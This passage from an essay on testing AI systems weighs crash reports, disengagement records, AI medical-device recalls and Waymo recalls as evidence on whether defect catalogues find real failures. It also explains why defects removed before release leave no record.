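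These combinations are easy to find after the accident, though. The method produces hundreds of others, and the records don't show that engineers would have singled out these three in advance or that a test would have reproduced them. Another reader might sort some cases differently.

### Crash reports and medical devices

Recalls are rare, so researchers have also used larger collections of records. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gathered 615 crash reports that companies had sent to the California Department of Motor Vehicles between 2018 and January 2024. They kept the 322 crashes in which the car was driving itself and exactly two parties were involved, and sorted them into 24 scenario types by how the vehicles were moving. Their automatic sorting rules were 98.1% accurate.

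The rear of the self-driving car was damaged most often, which suggests that other drivers frequently ran into it. About three quarters of the crashes caused only slight damage. Such a crash may still reveal a defect, for example if the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but a category such as "rear-end" doesn't distinguish this from a crash caused by a following driver looking at a phone. The scenarios are useful for choosing which traffic situations to simulate, but much less useful for checking a defect catalogue.

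Chen and colleagues' collection of bug fixes in self-driving software describes causes in the code but doesn't connect them with accidents on the road. To link the two, a company would have to identify the change that repaired each failure.

California has also collected reports of disengagements, in which a test car's automated system hands over control or its safety driver takes over. These reports can reveal failures that a person stopped in time. But drivers differ in how soon they intervene, and a company that drives on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that drives on easier streets, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing test methods.

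Medical devices have a longer history of public recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched US Food and Drug Administration recall records to 950 devices the agency had authorised by November 2024, and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (about 6%). The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

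Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that ordinary use soon revealed, but they don't show which kind of testing would have found those problems. "Diagnostic or measurement error" describes an effect. The cause could be a network trained on too few patients of some kind, a faulty sensor, or conventional software that displayed the wrong number, so the recall of a device that contains AI doesn't necessarily mean the AI was defective.

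### Failures that leave no record

Even complete and accurate records of every recall would give a distorted picture of defect-based testing, because they would leave out the defects it removed before release. Suppose a component has 20 serious defects. The developers test for the defects listed in a catalogue, and they find and repair 15. The other five, which the catalogue doesn't list, later cause recalls. A researcher who compares the recalls with the catalogue will find no matches and may conclude that the catalogue is useless, even though the developers used it to find three quarters of the defects.

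If a company ignores the defect catalogue, many of its recalls will match the entries. The matches would show that the catalogue describes real dangers, but not that its tests would have caught them. To interpret a company's recalls, a researcher has to know which classes of defect the company tested for before release and what the tests found.

A robotaxi company could make the same comparison as Ciupa and colleagues. For each release, it would record the defects found by class-based tests and by tests on a representative sample, with equal effort spent on each kind of test. It would then add the defects that caused failures in use, and give the list to somebody who doesn't know how each defect was found. That person would sort the defects into categories and rate the harm they could do.

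Recalls alone would provide too few cases. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the construction-zone recall as Waymo's sixth, so the two in November bring the total to eight. Minor events, such as when a car passed a school bus in September 2025 without receiving a citation, are probably far more common. Waymo found that event through its own monitoring, so at least one company already collects some of the data such a study would need.
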